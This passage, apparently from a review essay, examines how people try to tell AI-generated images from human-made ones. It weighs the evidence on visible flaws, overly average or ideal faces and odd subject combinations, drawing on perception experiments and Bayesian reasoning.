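The averages for the five generators differed enormously. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MagicMirror*, provide a useful comparison, because they had annotators look for flaws in about 340,000 generated images, some of them from the same systems:

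| Generator | Images recognized as AI (Högemann and colleagues) | Outputs with a flaw (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| Playground v2.5 | 68.3% | not tested |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 74.2% | 42.7% |
| Playground v2 | 82.7% | not tested |
| Kolors | 86.7% | 51.5% |

The three generators in both columns rank in the same order, as expected if people recognize AI images by their flaws. But the sizes of the differences don't match, since the two FLUX systems differ by only six percentage points in flaws and by 45 in recognition. Wang and colleagues' images often showed people, whose anatomy was the most common source of flaws. Högemann and colleagues chose only five images per generator, so a few outputs that happened to turn out well could account for much of the result.

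Participants mistook the FLUX.1-dev images for photographs 71% of the time, but correctly identified real photographs only 59% of the time. The more confident they felt about the FLUX.1-dev images, the more often they were wrong. Högemann and colleagues suggest that people looked for flaws, found few and became overconfident. If so, they treated a lack of obvious flaws as evidence that a picture was a photograph.

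The researchers sorted 511 written explanations, which contained 576 separate reasons. They discarded explanations that people had given for suspecting a real photograph.

| Reason for suspecting an AI image | Mentions | Most frequent details |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 190 | texture (108), colour (48), blur (28) |
| Meaning and logic | 178 | plants (82), interiors (50), water (29) |
| Physics | 82 | light and shadow (59), reflections (21) |
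| Geometry | 78 | lines (42), distortion (26), perspective (10) |
| Intuition | 48 | no specific feature |

One participant noticed that a window did not reflect a palm tree, and another noticed that the angles of the shadows did not match. Participants mostly made such comments about images from the four generators other than FLUX.1-dev. For FLUX.1-dev images, they seldom mentioned shadows, perspective or reflections and tended to complain that a scene was too clean, too well aligned or somehow uncomfortable to look at.

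FLUX.1-dev also received only 35 of the 511 comments, but people commented to explain why they thought an image was AI-generated, and few thought so about these images. Assuming everyone who commented had also answered "AI", there were about 23 comments for every hundred "AI" answers on FLUX.1-dev and about 29 on the others. The kind of reason people gave changed more than how often they gave one.

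The analysis left out comments on real photographs, so it cannot show how well any of these reasons distinguished AI images from real ones. Participants called 41% of the real photographs AI-generated, and some presumably thought they saw wrong shadows or crooked lines in those photographs too.

### Why viewers meet fewer mistakes

A visible mistake can help a viewer only if the generator makes it and the person using the generator leaves it in.

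Generators have improved at the first stage, though unevenly. Wang and colleagues also gave 14 systems the same 800 prompts and checked the images for flaws with an automated assessor. By that measure, about 37% of images from OpenAI's GPT-image-1 failed, compared with 51% from SDXL, an older version of Stable Diffusion. Newer systems generally did better, but FLUX.1-dev beat two more recent ones. The researchers attribute this to its tendency to put subjects in stable, common poses, which are apparently easier to get right.

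Image generators have become much better at lettering. In 2024, Alexander could still assume that legible text was a sign of a human artist. *GenShield* (2026), a paper on detecting and correcting flaws in AI images, describes Google's Nano-Banana-Pro as rendering text accurately in several languages. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 produces art with fewer visible artifacts and more coherent fine detail than earlier models. Kim and Kim suggest that ChatGPT-4o portraits may have been harder to recognize because they had "fewer overtly diagnostic deviations", though they limit this claim to the images they studied.

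Mistakes in hands have been harder to eliminate. *ArtifactLens* (2026) lists the labels used in five collections of flawed AI images, and the most frequent label in each is for hands. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a test of whether AI models understand conspicuous flaws, could still draw examples from Google's Imagen 4. According to *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), generated people look much more realistic than before, but wrong finger counts and distorted faces still occur in challenging cases.

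In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote deliberately challenging prompts, with several people or objects in contact with one another. They generated 651 images with Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX, and had 29 participants spend about ten hours each marking defects in 600 of them. About half of the set showed people and hands, and the rest showed objects and scenes. Most participants found no defect in 136 of the images of objects and scenes, but in only 18 of those of people and hands. The prompts were difficult and the participants inspected the images very carefully, so somebody who scrolls past a simple portrait will notice far fewer defects.

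At the second stage, the user throws out bad results. In the uncurated phase of their experiment, Kamali and colleagues took 39 chosen images and generated at least 11 new ones from each image's prompt. The chosen images were harder to recognize as AI-generated than 84% of the new ones. For one prompt, people recognized the chosen image 37% of the time and the new ones between 42% and 83% of the time. Someone who generates a dozen pictures and posts the best one removes most of the evidence without using a better generator.

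The benefit was largest for the most convincing images. When people had recognized the chosen image as AI-generated only 30% to 50% of the time, they did 31 percentage points better on the uncurated versions, compared with 4 points better when they had recognized it more than 80% of the time. Curation alone probably does not explain all of the 31 points, because the researchers grouped the images by how well they had fooled people. An image that fooled most people is likely to be an unusually lucky output, so another attempt at the same prompt would tend to look worse.

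The prompt also limits what selection can achieve. New images generated from a prompt for a portrait of an American woman on a university faculty were hard to recognize as AI-generated. But a prompt for a family photo of a Persian woman astronaut with her husband and two toddlers kept producing images that people easily recognized.

### What a mistake is worth as evidence

How far a mistake should change a viewer's mind depends on how often each kind of picture contains one:

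odds of AI after seeing a mistake = odds of AI before × (share of AI images with a mistake ÷ share of human-made images with an apparent mistake)

The word "apparent" matters because a viewer may see a mistake where the artist made none. The same formula applies to a picture without an apparent mistake, but it uses the shares of pictures that have no apparent mistakes.

The following calculation is illustrative. A viewer judges 1,000 AI images and 1,000 human-made ones, notices every mistake, and also sees what looks like a mistake in 20 of the human-made images. In the first row, the generator makes mistakes in 40% of its outputs and people post everything. In the second, they discard five out of six flawed outputs, so 10% of the AI images they post contain mistakes. In the third, they discard the same share of flawed outputs, but a better generator makes mistakes in only 16% of its outputs,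 so about 3% of the posted AI images contain mistakes.

| | AI images with a mistake | Human-made images with an apparent mistake | Chance of AI if there is a mistake | Chance of AI if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People post everything | 400 | 20 | 95% | 38% |
| People discard most flawed outputs | 100 | 20 | 83% | 48% |
| They also use a better generator | 30 | 20 | 60% | 50% |

Before looking, the viewer should put the chance that an image is AI-made at 50%. In the second row, a mistake is still good evidence, raising that chance to 83%, but the absence of one lowers it by only two points. Someone who answers "AI" for every picture with a mistake and "human" for all the others would be right 54% of the time. Of their 920 errors, 900 would be AI images without a visible mistake, and only 20 would be human images with one.

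The result depends heavily on the number of human-made pictures in which the viewer sees a mistake, which is 20 here. A more suspicious viewer might see one in 100. In the second row, that viewer would be equally likely to see a mistake in an AI picture and a human-made one, so seeing a mistake would not help tell them apart.

### Ingres's Greek and Savoldo's anatomy

Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer*, one of the paintings in the AI Art Turing Test, has a correct inscription that looked like a mistake. Alexander normally rejected pictures with writing, but he noticed the inscription only after he had chosen the painting. The largest letters, on the temple, look like "OMHP" to an English reader. They are Greek and spell Homer's name, with H standing for a long *e* and P for *r*. According to Astral Codex Ten, Alexander kept the painting because he was curious how many people would call a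 famous work AI-generated just because its text looked like gibberish.

Sixty percent of respondents judged this painting to be AI-made, compared with an average of 37% for the human pictures in the test, even though respondents generally leaned towards "human" for nineteenth-century art. Something about the painting evidently outweighed its style. The lettering is the obvious candidate, but the painting is also crowded, symmetrical and very smoothly finished, and nobody judged a version without the lettering. A fair test would show one group the original and another group a copy with the lettering removed from the temple front.

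In Giovanni Girolamo Savoldo's *The Mourning of Christ*, from the early sixteenth century, the painter himself may have made a mistake. A few respondents protested that the anatomy was so wrong that the picture must be AI-generated. Alexander suggested that Savoldo may not have been very good at anatomy. Most people were not misled, and this was the picture respondents were most confident was human. They may not have noticed the anatomy, or they may have trusted the look of an old painting more.

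Treating such flaws as signs of AI was especially unwise in this test, because Alexander had thrown out the deformed AI submissions but kept the Savoldo despite its bad anatomy and the Ingres despite its strange lettering. An obvious deformity could therefore be a sign of human work. Respondents could not have known how strictly he had filtered the AI images, but anyone who sees a picture that somebody else has chosen faces a milder form of the same problem.

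Photographs can mislead in this way too. Kamali and colleagues note that a fish-eye lens warps straight lines much as a generator's perspective errors do, although they found that real photographs rarely contain definitive flaws. An extra finger is probably better evidence of AI than an awkward shoulder, because a painter who struggles with proportion still knows how many fingers a hand has. None of these experiments tested this, since they did not compare human artists' mistakes with those of generators.

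## Shapes that look too ideal

Some viewers suspect a picture is AI-generated because they can find nothing wrong with it. The skin has no pores, the two halves of the face match, the windows line up, and the viewer decides that no person would have made it so tidy. Participants in Högemann and colleagues' experiment made this complaint about rooms and landscapes generated by FLUX.1-dev, and some of Gajewska's students found DALL-E 2 pictures too ideal. This cue is harder to check than a sixth finger, because viewers can't tell from how bodies or light work how tidy a picture should be.

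People who call a picture too ideal may mean that its surfaces are too smooth, its forms too regular, or its subject too average. Smooth surfaces include waxy skin and colour that shades evenly from light to dark. Regularity describes how the parts of one picture relate to each other, as in a symmetrical face or evenly spaced columns. An average face or house is close to the typical example of its category, so its averageness depends on what other faces or houses look like.

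A pictured face can be smooth, symmetrical or average without being all three. A caricature can have smooth skin and an enormous nose, and an old man's face can be symmetrical and deeply wrinkled. Perfect symmetry is itself slightly unusual, since nearly every real face is a little lopsided. But in generated faces the three qualities often occur together, because blending many faces cancels out their individual blemishes and lopsidedness, which makes the average face smooth and symmetrical too.

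### Why generated faces may drift towards the average

Miller and colleagues argue that generators favour common features, and may exaggerate them, because these features appear in the training images far more often than rare ones. The faces in their experiments came from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is an older type of generator than diffusion models. A GAN has two neural networks: one turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the other classifies images as generated or real. Training penalizes the first network whenever the second correctly identifies its images as generated, so the images become more convincing.

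A further step can push GAN faces towards the middle, as Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, explain. Unusual lists of numbers tend to give poor images, so users can apply the "truncation trick", which moves every list part of the way towards the average one:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Here w is the list that encodes a face, w̄ is the average list, and ψ is a number between 0 and 1. With ψ = 0.7, each face's list moves 30% closer to the average. The images look better but vary less. Diffusion models don't use this trick, and they often produce more varied images.

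Ivory and Nightingale then measured 400 photographs of real faces, 400 StyleGAN2 faces and 400 faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. They used software to locate 478 points on each face and calculated how far these lay from the average real face of the same gender and race. The mean distance was 0.053 for real faces, 0.046 for StyleGAN2 and 0.047 for Firefly. Both kinds of AI face were reliably more average than the real ones and did not differ reliably from each other, so truncation can't be the only cause.

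The difference is about half a standard deviation, so a judge who perceived these distances perfectly and used nothing else would be right only about 60% of the time.

### Face-space

Face-space theory, proposed by the psychologist Tim Valentine in 1991, describes how averageness affects viewers. It treats each face as a point in a space with many dimensions. The theory doesn't specify the dimensions, but they could be features such as the width of the nose or the distance between the eyes. The average face lies at the centre, where faces are most densely packed, and they become sparser towards the edges.

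A face near the centre resembles many other faces, so it looks familiar, and people tend to find it attractive. It is also harder to remember, because people confuse it with similar faces. A face with a very long chin resembles few others, so people can pick it out more easily later.

A very typical face could be a sign of AI because hardly anyone is typical in every respect. Suppose that faces vary independently along 50 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1. The usual distance of a real face from the average face is then about 7, and only about 1% of real faces are closer than 5.5. If a generator moves every face 30% of the way towards the average, the usual distance falls to about 4.9, and only about one real face in a thousand is that close. No single feature of such a face would look unusual.

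Actual faces overlap far more than this, as Ivory and Nightingale's measurements show, partly because real features don't vary independently. But the example illustrates how a face made entirely of ordinary features can still be rare.

### AI faces that looked more human than real ones

Miller and colleagues suspected that average-looking AI faces might seem more human than real faces. About 69% of the faces in StyleGAN2's training data were White, so the researchers expected White AI faces to be especially average and convincing. They first reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid with 315 participants. Participants called White AI faces human 69.5% of the time and real White faces only 52.2% of the time. For faces of other races, the figures were 50.5% for AI faces and 51.3% for real ones, so participants could not tell them apart, but neither kind consistently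 seemed more human.

In Miller and colleagues' own experiment, 124 White residents of the United States each judged 50 of the White AI faces and 50 of the real ones, one at a time and without a time limit. The set contained no AI faces with obvious flaws. Participants called 65.9% of the AI faces human, compared with 51.1% of the real ones. Four of the five faces most often judged human were AI-generated, and four of the five most often judged AI were photographs of real people. Miller and colleagues call this effect AI hyperrealism.

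Participants who made more errors on AI faces tended to be more confident (r = 0.39), while on real faces, more confident participants tended to make fewer errors (r = −0.24). About half of the participants sorted the faces the wrong way round, and their confidence was a misleading guide to which of their answers were right. Outside the laboratory, someone who is wrongly certain that a profile picture is real has no reason to investigate it further.

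The researchers' lens-model analysis of the 14 rated attributes estimates how much each one contributed to these judgments, with the others held constant. Six made a reliable contribution:

| Attribute | AI faces compared with real ones | Answer it encouraged | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportions | better | human | −0.47 |
| Familiarity | more familiar | human | −0.11 |
| Memorability | less memorable | human | −0.10 |
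| Attractiveness | more attractive | AI | +0.15 |
| Symmetry | more symmetrical | AI | +0.15 |
| Lighting and shadows | more consistent | AI | +0.07 |

A negative number means that the attribute led people to the wrong answer. Together, the misleading attributes (−0.67) outweighed the helpful ones (+0.37). The 14 attributes explained only about half of the overall effect, leaving −0.22 out of −0.41 unexplained.

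Face-space theory correctly predicted these differences in familiarity, attractiveness and memorability. It explains the mistaken answers less directly, because people did not respond to averageness itself.

The ratings contained more information than the participants used. A machine-learning classifier that received only the 14 average ratings for each face sorted 94% of the faces correctly, while the best participant got 80%. This comparison favours the classifier, which had learned from labelled faces and used ratings that were each averaged over about 20 people. Each participant had only their own impression and got no feedback on their answers.

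### People with exceptional face recognition

Averageness might still help viewers who notice it. In 2026, James Dunn, David White and colleagues tested this with super-recognizers, people who score exceptionally well on face recognition tests. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 36 super-recognizers and 89 motivated controls judged 200 White faces, half of them AI-generated. The controls were right 50.7% of the time, about the same as guessing, and the super-recognizers were right 57.3% of the time.

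Dunn's team also mapped the faces in face-space, using measurements from neural networks that recognize people. The AI faces lay closer to the centre than the real ones. Super-recognizers tended to answer "AI" when a face was near the centre, while the controls did not. The controls were more influenced by age and often answered wrongly because they took older-looking faces for real.

When the researchers pooled the answers of eight super-recognizers, accuracy rose significantly, but pooling the controls' answers brought no improvement. We would expect this if only the super-recognizers were picking up a valid cue, because pooling cancels random errors but can't produce information that none of the judges had.

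Amy Dawel, who worked on both this study and the 2023 one, calls the AI faces "too good to be true" in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026). The phrase describes the faces' position on the map better than it describes what most people see. The super-recognizers' advantage was small, and some controls did better than some super-recognizers. The faces also closely resemble Miller and colleagues' set in number, race and how the researchers matched them, so the finding may be weak evidence about newer generators.

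It is also uncertain whether super-recognizers respond to averageness itself. Ivory and Nightingale compared their measurements with earlier participants' answers and found that accuracy did not change reliably as faces became more average, in any of the 24 combinations of source, gender and race. They suggest that measured averageness may differ from perceived averageness, or that super-recognizers may use another cue and mistake it for averageness. Their result agrees with Dunn's finding that ordinary viewers did not use a face's closeness to the centre.

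### Experiments that disagree

Hyperrealism does not always appear. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 172 people aged 18 to 30 a racially diverse set of 20 real faces and 20 Firefly faces, for 2.75 seconds each. Participants called about 74% of the real faces real, but only 43% of the AI ones. Their mean d′ was 0.85, compared with −0.49 in Miller and colleagues' 2023 experiment. They also rated the AI faces as slightly more likely to stand out in a crowd than the real ones (3.18 against 3.05 on a five-point scale), whereas the AI faces in the 2023 study had seemed less distinctive than the real ones.

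These ratings of distinctiveness are weaker evidence than participants' answers about whether each face was real. Participants rated each face just after giving that answer, so a face they thought was fake may have seemed more distinctive for that reason. Miller and colleagues' raters, by contrast, did not know that any of the faces were AI-generated. In Ivory and Nightingale's measurements, Firefly faces were also closer to the average shape than real faces were, although shape leaves out skin, hair and lighting, which can also make a face stand out.

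Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, found no hyperrealism either. They used only White faces, took the AI ones from the website Generated Photos, and showed them all as grey ovals without hair. Their 54 participants correctly identified both real and AI faces about 65% of the time.

But hyperrealism has also appeared with a newer generator and a diverse set of faces. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, gave ChatGPT 96 photographs and asked it to create a fictional person matching each one in gender, ethnicity, lighting and background. Their 110 participants were right 43% of the time and had a d′ of −0.50, almost the same as in 2023.

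| Experiment | Generator | Faces | AI faces called real | Real faces called real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | StyleGAN2 | White | 66% | 51% |
| Kramer and colleagues | ChatGPT | diverse | about 72% | 58% |
| Sulimani and colleagues | Generated Photos | White | 35% | 65% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Firefly | diverse | 43% | 74% |

Ivory and colleagues suggest that the type of generator and the range of faces could explain why their result differs from the 2023 one. There is direct evidence that the generator matters. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* describes an experiment by Alexis McGuire and colleagues in which 169 people found diffusion faces less realistic than GAN faces. But diffusion itself doesn't seem to make faces unconvincing. Kramer and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's images to DALL-E, which they describe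 as a diffusion model, and these images fooled people more often than the StyleGAN2 faces had.

The range of faces doesn't explain the pattern by itself either. Miller and colleagues' reanalysis showed that it mattered for StyleGAN2, but Kramer and colleagues found hyperrealism with a diverse set of faces, and Sulimani and colleagues did not find it with only White faces.

Editing may also explain why ChatGPT's faces fooled people in Kramer and colleagues' study. The faces looked cleaner than the photographs, so the researchers adjusted the brightness, contrast, colour and blur of each one to resemble its match. This may have hidden the polish that gives AI faces away while leaving the well-proportioned features that make them convincing. Kim and Kim's participants recognized about 85% of AI portraits, some of which came from ChatGPT-4o, so ChatGPT's images do not always fool people. Showing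 the same faces with and without the adjustments would test this explanation, but Kramer and colleagues showed only the adjusted versions.

Preparation may have mattered too. Ivory and colleagues first showed participants four labelled examples of each kind of face and gave them a few practice trials with feedback. Sulimani and colleagues' participants had already seen every face twice before they were asked which were real. In the table, people were fooled only in the experiments by Miller and colleagues and by Kramer and colleagues, and neither team describes any such preparation. But there are only four experiments, and they differ in many other ways, so this could easily be a coincidence.

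### Memory for AI faces

Sulimani and colleagues seem to have found that people remember AI faces better than real ones, the opposite of what we would expect if AI faces are more average. Participants first rated the attractiveness of 32 faces without knowing that a memory test would follow. They gave the AI faces an average of 4.6 out of 7 and the real ones 3.6. They then saw pairs of faces, each with one they had rated and one new, and picked the one they had seen before. They were right 72.9% of the time when that face was AI-generated and 66.6% when it was real.

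The results for each type of pair tell a different story:

| Old face | New face | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 74.8% |
| AI | AI | 65.5% |
| AI | Real | 79.8% |
| Real | AI | 58.2% |

When both faces in a pair were of the same kind, participants did better with real faces, as face-space theory predicts. The advantage for AI faces came entirely from the mixed pairs. In those, participants picked the AI face 79.8% of the time when they had seen it before and 41.8% of the time when they had not. Overall, they chose it in about 61% of mixed pairs, so they had a general bias towards choosing it.

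Signal detection theory can separate this leaning from how well people remember the faces. Its measure of memory, d′, is about 0.95 for pairs of real faces, 0.56 for pairs of AI faces and 0.74 for mixed pairs, roughly halfway between the two. On this reading, people remembered the AI faces less well but found them more familiar. Sulimani and colleagues similarly suggest that participants confused new AI faces with ones they had already seen because AI faces resemble one another.

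Each participant saw only eight pairs of each type, and the old faces were the same images as before, only smaller. People may therefore have remembered some of the pictures rather than the faces. Still, the result on balance supports face-space theory.

### Why "too perfect" suggests AI but good proportions suggest a person

People who call a picture too perfect usually mean that AI made it. But participants in Miller and colleagues' study treated good proportions as a sign of a real person. These judgments seem contradictory if perfection is a single property.

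In the same experiment, symmetry, attractiveness and smooth skin all pushed people towards answering "AI", and only proportions pushed them strongly the other way. A viewer can think that a face's features fit together well, which seems human, but that its skin looks like plastic, which seems artificial. McGuire and colleagues' participants also separated looking trustworthy from looking real. Lancaster University reports that they trusted diffusion faces most, at 4.70 out of 7, compared with 4.36 for GAN faces and 4.03 for real ones, although they found the diffusion faces less realistic than the GAN ones.

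The wording of the question about proportions may explain part of the puzzle. Miller and colleagues based it on participants' comments about proportion and about whether the features worked as a whole. A low rating could therefore mean that something about the face looked wrong, and a high rating that nothing did. If so, participants judged well-proportioned faces to be human because they expected AI to make mistakes in anatomy and saw none, not because they found the proportions ideal. People seem to have judged the FLUX.1-dev scenes in much the same way.

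This explanation has the most evidence, but the evidence consists of correlations across 200 faces. Symmetry and proportions are related, so it is hard to estimate their separate effects.

Another possibility is that people apply different standards to paintings and photographs. A painting with no uneven edges or visible brushstrokes may not look handmade. In a photograph, regular features can simply be the sitter's own, while irregular ones may look like a generator's mistake. This is plausible, but none of these experiments asked people to judge the same faces as both paintings and photographs.

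The format of the test could also matter. Gajewska's participants saw two pictures together and could choose the more ideal one as AI, whereas Miller and colleagues' participants saw one face at a time. But some people who saw images one at a time still complained that they looked too ideal. One of Miller and colleagues' participants mentioned faces that were "overly symmetrical", and Högemann and colleagues' participants objected to scenes that were too clean. Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025), in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, ran a paired test with StyleGAN faces and found that cues in the AI faces misled people more than cues in the real ones. However, they did not design the test to show what information people use, and they had no single-image version for comparison.

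Finally, people may give reasons that differ from what influenced them. Ivory and colleagues tested this in part by asking participants, after the last face, how much they had used each of eight attributes. Participants said they had relied most on image quality, but their reported use of image quality, symmetry or proportions had no reliable connection with their answers. Only skin smoothness stood out, because people who reported using it more answered "AI" more often and were more accurate.

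The reason "too smooth" was therefore somewhat related to people's judgments, and it seems to have helped them with this set. Ivory and colleagues suggest that generators average out the variations that give real skin its texture. But they compared people, not faces, and did not measure whether the Firefly faces had smoother skin. Smoothness did not reliably help people tell AI faces from real ones in Miller and colleagues' set, so it may be a useful cue for only some generators.

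### Clean forms in human work

Most of this evidence concerns photographs of faces and may not apply to illustrations. Miller and colleagues suggest that DALL-E's artwork could become more typical in the same way, but they tested only faces. Averageness would also be harder to measure in art. Software can compare faces point by point because their eyes and noses are in roughly the same places, but a landscape and a still life have no such matching points. Users can also move a picture away from the generator's default by asking for wrinkles, rough brushwork or an unusual composition.

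People also make clean and regular pictures on purpose. Illustrators learn to build figures from simple solids, balance proportions and tidy hesitant outlines. Drawing programs can steady a shaky line or copy each stroke to the other side of a face. Ingres gave *The Apotheosis of Homer* its symmetry and polish long before such tools existed. Portrait photographers retouch skin and use soft, even light for a similar effect.

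A clean picture is therefore stronger evidence of AI in genres where people's work is usually rougher. Perfect symmetry would be surprising in a quick pencil sketch but is normal in a logo or a character design for an animated film. Artists trained to remove every irregularity are most at risk of having their work mistaken for AI, because suspicious viewers look for that regularity.

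## Odd combinations of subjects: machine error or human imagination

Some viewers suspect that a picture was made by AI because it looks too regular, and others because it looks too strange. Some may think only a machine would produce a picture of a dog in a spacesuit, while others may think only a person would imagine it. Whether either judgment is justified depends partly on what viewers mean by "strange".

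### Three kinds of oddness

An incongruous subject combines things that do not normally go together, such as a dog in a spacesuit, however well it is drawn. Viewers can name everything in the picture, and only the combination is unusual.

Local incoherence means that details don't fit together or don't form a recognizable object. A staircase may end at a blank wall, or an ornament may not resemble a leaf, a face or anything else when viewed closely. The subject of the image can be ordinary. The term covers many visible mistakes, such as a strap that merges into a jacket, but also details that make no sense together even though they break no rule of anatomy, spelling or physics.

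*Visual Indeterminacy in GAN Art* (Hertzmann, 2019) takes the term "visual indeterminacy" from the artist Robert Pepperell. An indeterminate image seems realistic at first, but nobody can find a consistent arrangement of objects in the picture as a whole. Many confusing pictures suddenly make sense after a while, but an indeterminate one never does, so the viewer keeps searching.

Hertzmann distinguishes this from blur, which only makes an image ambiguous, and from double images such as Rubin's vase, which people can see as either a vase or two faces. Both readings of the vase are consistent. So are both readings of Giuseppe Arcimboldo's sixteenth-century heads made of fruit and vegetables, which have an incongruous subject but coherent details.

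### Gajewska's experiment

Gajewska's experiment, which included the astronaut dog, dealt mostly with odd combinations of subjects. Her 46 students first rated how much they liked four pictures. The AI-generated ones averaged 3.3 out of 5 and the human-made ones 3.2, which is not a reliable difference. The students then looked at five pairs of pictures and said which picture in each pair AI had created and why. They also judged three single pictures.

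| AI-generated picture | Human-made picture | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shiba inu astronaut as a 16th-century oil painting | *Cat*, Léa Roche | 50.0% |
| Dog smoking a cigar in a bubble bath | *Labradoodle*, Lee Ann Shepard | 80.4% |
| Variation on Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* | *The Kiss*, Gustav Klimt | 93.5% |
| Donald Trump | *Donald Trump in Drag Dragrace*, Alfredo Rodriguez | 87.0% |
| Astronaut riding a horse | *Is-Anyone-Out-There*, Alan Bean | 65.2% |
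| None (single image) | *Slow and steady*, Mike Winkelmann | 50.0% |
| Teddy bears mixing chemicals as mad scientists | None (single image) | 67.4% |
| Melancholy puppy drinking coffee in a diner, after Edward Hopper | None (single image) | 21.7% |

Participants were right 75.2% of the time on the pairs, which is reliably better than guessing. On the single pictures they were right 46.4% of the time, which is not reliably different from guessing.

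Both averages depend heavily on individual pictures. *The Kiss* is one of the most famous paintings in the world, so participants could recognize the original without judging any cue. Without that pair, average accuracy on the pairs falls to 70.7%. Without the puppy, the two remaining single pictures average 58.7%. The two formats also used different pictures. Each percentage comes from only 46 people, so the 50% for the astronaut dog has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

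The puppy is the most informative of the three single pictures. A dog drinking coffee is as odd as a dog in a spacesuit, yet 78% of participants thought a person had made the puppy picture. Gajewska points out that participants had complained of a "weird combination" in the bathtub and horse pictures, but most still accepted the puppy as human work. Evidently, an odd subject alone did not determine their answers. A well-known painter's style may have made the puppy more convincing, as it seems to have done for landscapes in other tests.

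### The reasons participants gave

Half of the participants correctly chose the astronaut dog as the AI image, and some of them said its shapes were "too ideal". Those who chose the cat found that picture a little muddled. The unusual subject of the dog picture looked chaotic to some participants and creative to others. For the dog in the bath, participants again mentioned shapes that were too ideal and an odd mixture of topics.

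Participants were similarly divided over the human-made picture of Trump in drag. Some argued that only a person could have made it, because the joke requires knowledge of politics and of Trump. Others saw several topics that did not belong together and thought an AI system could have produced the picture from suitable keywords. Forty of the 46 participants recognized the picture as human-made, so at most six could have judged it AI-made for the second reason.

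Gajewska summarizes the reasons briefly and presents them as word clouds, which print frequent words in larger type. She removed function words first, which usually removes "not" as well, so a cloud may not distinguish "creative" from "not creative". She also doesn't report how many people gave each reason or how often those people were right. Her results therefore show that people read the same oddity in opposite ways, but not how common or accurate each reading is. The AI pictures came from DALL-E 2, which OpenAI introduced in 2022, and newer systems may combine subjects more smoothly.

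### From an unusual combination to a maker

The participants who suspected a machine and those who credited a person started from the same observation:

| | Suspecting a machine | Crediting a person |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | The combination is unusual. | The combination is unusual. |
| Second premise | Machines combine things without understanding them. | People combine things by using their imagination. |
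| Conclusion | A machine made the picture. | A person made the picture. |

Whether a picture of a dog in a spacesuit is bizarre depends on what we compare it with. Dogs don't normally wear spacesuits, but the subject may be fairly ordinary for a picture, because artists have long shown animals doing human things. Cassius Marcellus Coolidge, for example, was painting dogs playing poker in the early twentieth century.

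The two second premises can both be true. If machines combine things blindly and people combine them imaginatively, both will produce dogs in spacesuits. To draw either conclusion, we would need to know which of them does so more often, and neither premise establishes that. We also don't need to decide whether an image generator understands anything, because one that understood dogs perfectly might produce more dogs in spacesuits or fewer.

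People also compare a picture with what they have seen before, so an unfamiliar one can suggest either AI or a person, depending on whose work they know better. Scott Alexander, who included an AI picture called "Weird Bird" in the AI Art Turing Test, remarked on Astral Codex Ten that he had never seen a human make that exact type of bird. A test-taker who got 44 of the 50 pictures right explains on the blog Coagulopath that several looked human because they resembled no AI image the blogger had seen.

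Chen and colleagues quote similar disagreements in the explanations people gave in that test. One person suspected AI because many details seemed "nonsensically placed". Another saw mistakes in perspective and answered "human", believing a machine wouldn't make them.

### The same dog at 75% and at 25%

Bayes' rule makes the missing premise explicit:

chance of AI = p × a ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × h]

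Here p is the share of pictures that are AI-generated, a is the share of AI pictures with an odd combination of subjects, and h is the share of human-made pictures with one. Suppose three viewers all expect half the pictures to be AI-generated (p = 50%) but have different beliefs about a and h. The numbers are invented.

| Viewer's belief | a | h | Chance of AI if the subject is odd | Chance of AI if it is ordinary |
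|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines produce more odd subjects | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |
| People produce more odd subjects | 10% | 30% | 25% | 56% |
| Both produce them equally often | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

The first viewer calculates 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.05), or 75%, and the second calculates 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.15), or 25%. Both see the same dog and reason correctly, and they disagree only about how common such pictures are in the two collections, which they could settle by counting.

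The last column helps check whether a viewer really believes in the cue. A viewer who takes an odd subject as a sign of AI should also take an ordinary subject as a weak sign of human work. Viewers who do only the first are applying the rule inconsistently.

The judgment also depends on the share of AI images the viewer expects. If the second viewer visits a website where 80% of pictures are AI-generated, the chance that a picture with an odd subject is AI-generated becomes 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.06), or about 57%. That viewer should answer "AI" while still believing that odd subjects are more typical of people.

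A count of odd combinations would apply only to the collection counted. Researchers can even design a collection that makes the cue useless. Kamali and colleagues first collected real photographs of common and uncommon activities, then generated AI images of similar scenes. One of the photographs they imitated was a news picture of a Ukrainian soldier getting married. When the real and AI-generated collections contain roughly the same scenes, a given subject is about equally common in both, so it is almost no help in telling whether an image is AI-generated.

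### The person who wrote the prompt

The prompt for the astronaut dog was "Portrait of a shiba inu astronaut, oil painting, 16th century", which already contained everything incongruous about the picture. The participants who saw human imagination in the picture were therefore partly right, since somebody had imagined a dog in a spacesuit, but they wrongly inferred that the same person had painted it.

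The idea that AI could produce the Trump picture from keywords also leaves out whoever chose the keywords. Software can turn "Trump" and "drag" into a picture, but the joke is in the choice to combine them, which somebody would have to make. An odd subject is mostly evidence about whoever had the idea, and the same kind of person could use a brush or a generator.

The share of AI pictures with odd subjects depends largely on what people ask for. The same generator will produce many strange subjects if most of its users want jokes and fantasy scenes, but few if most want pictures of office meetings for company brochures.

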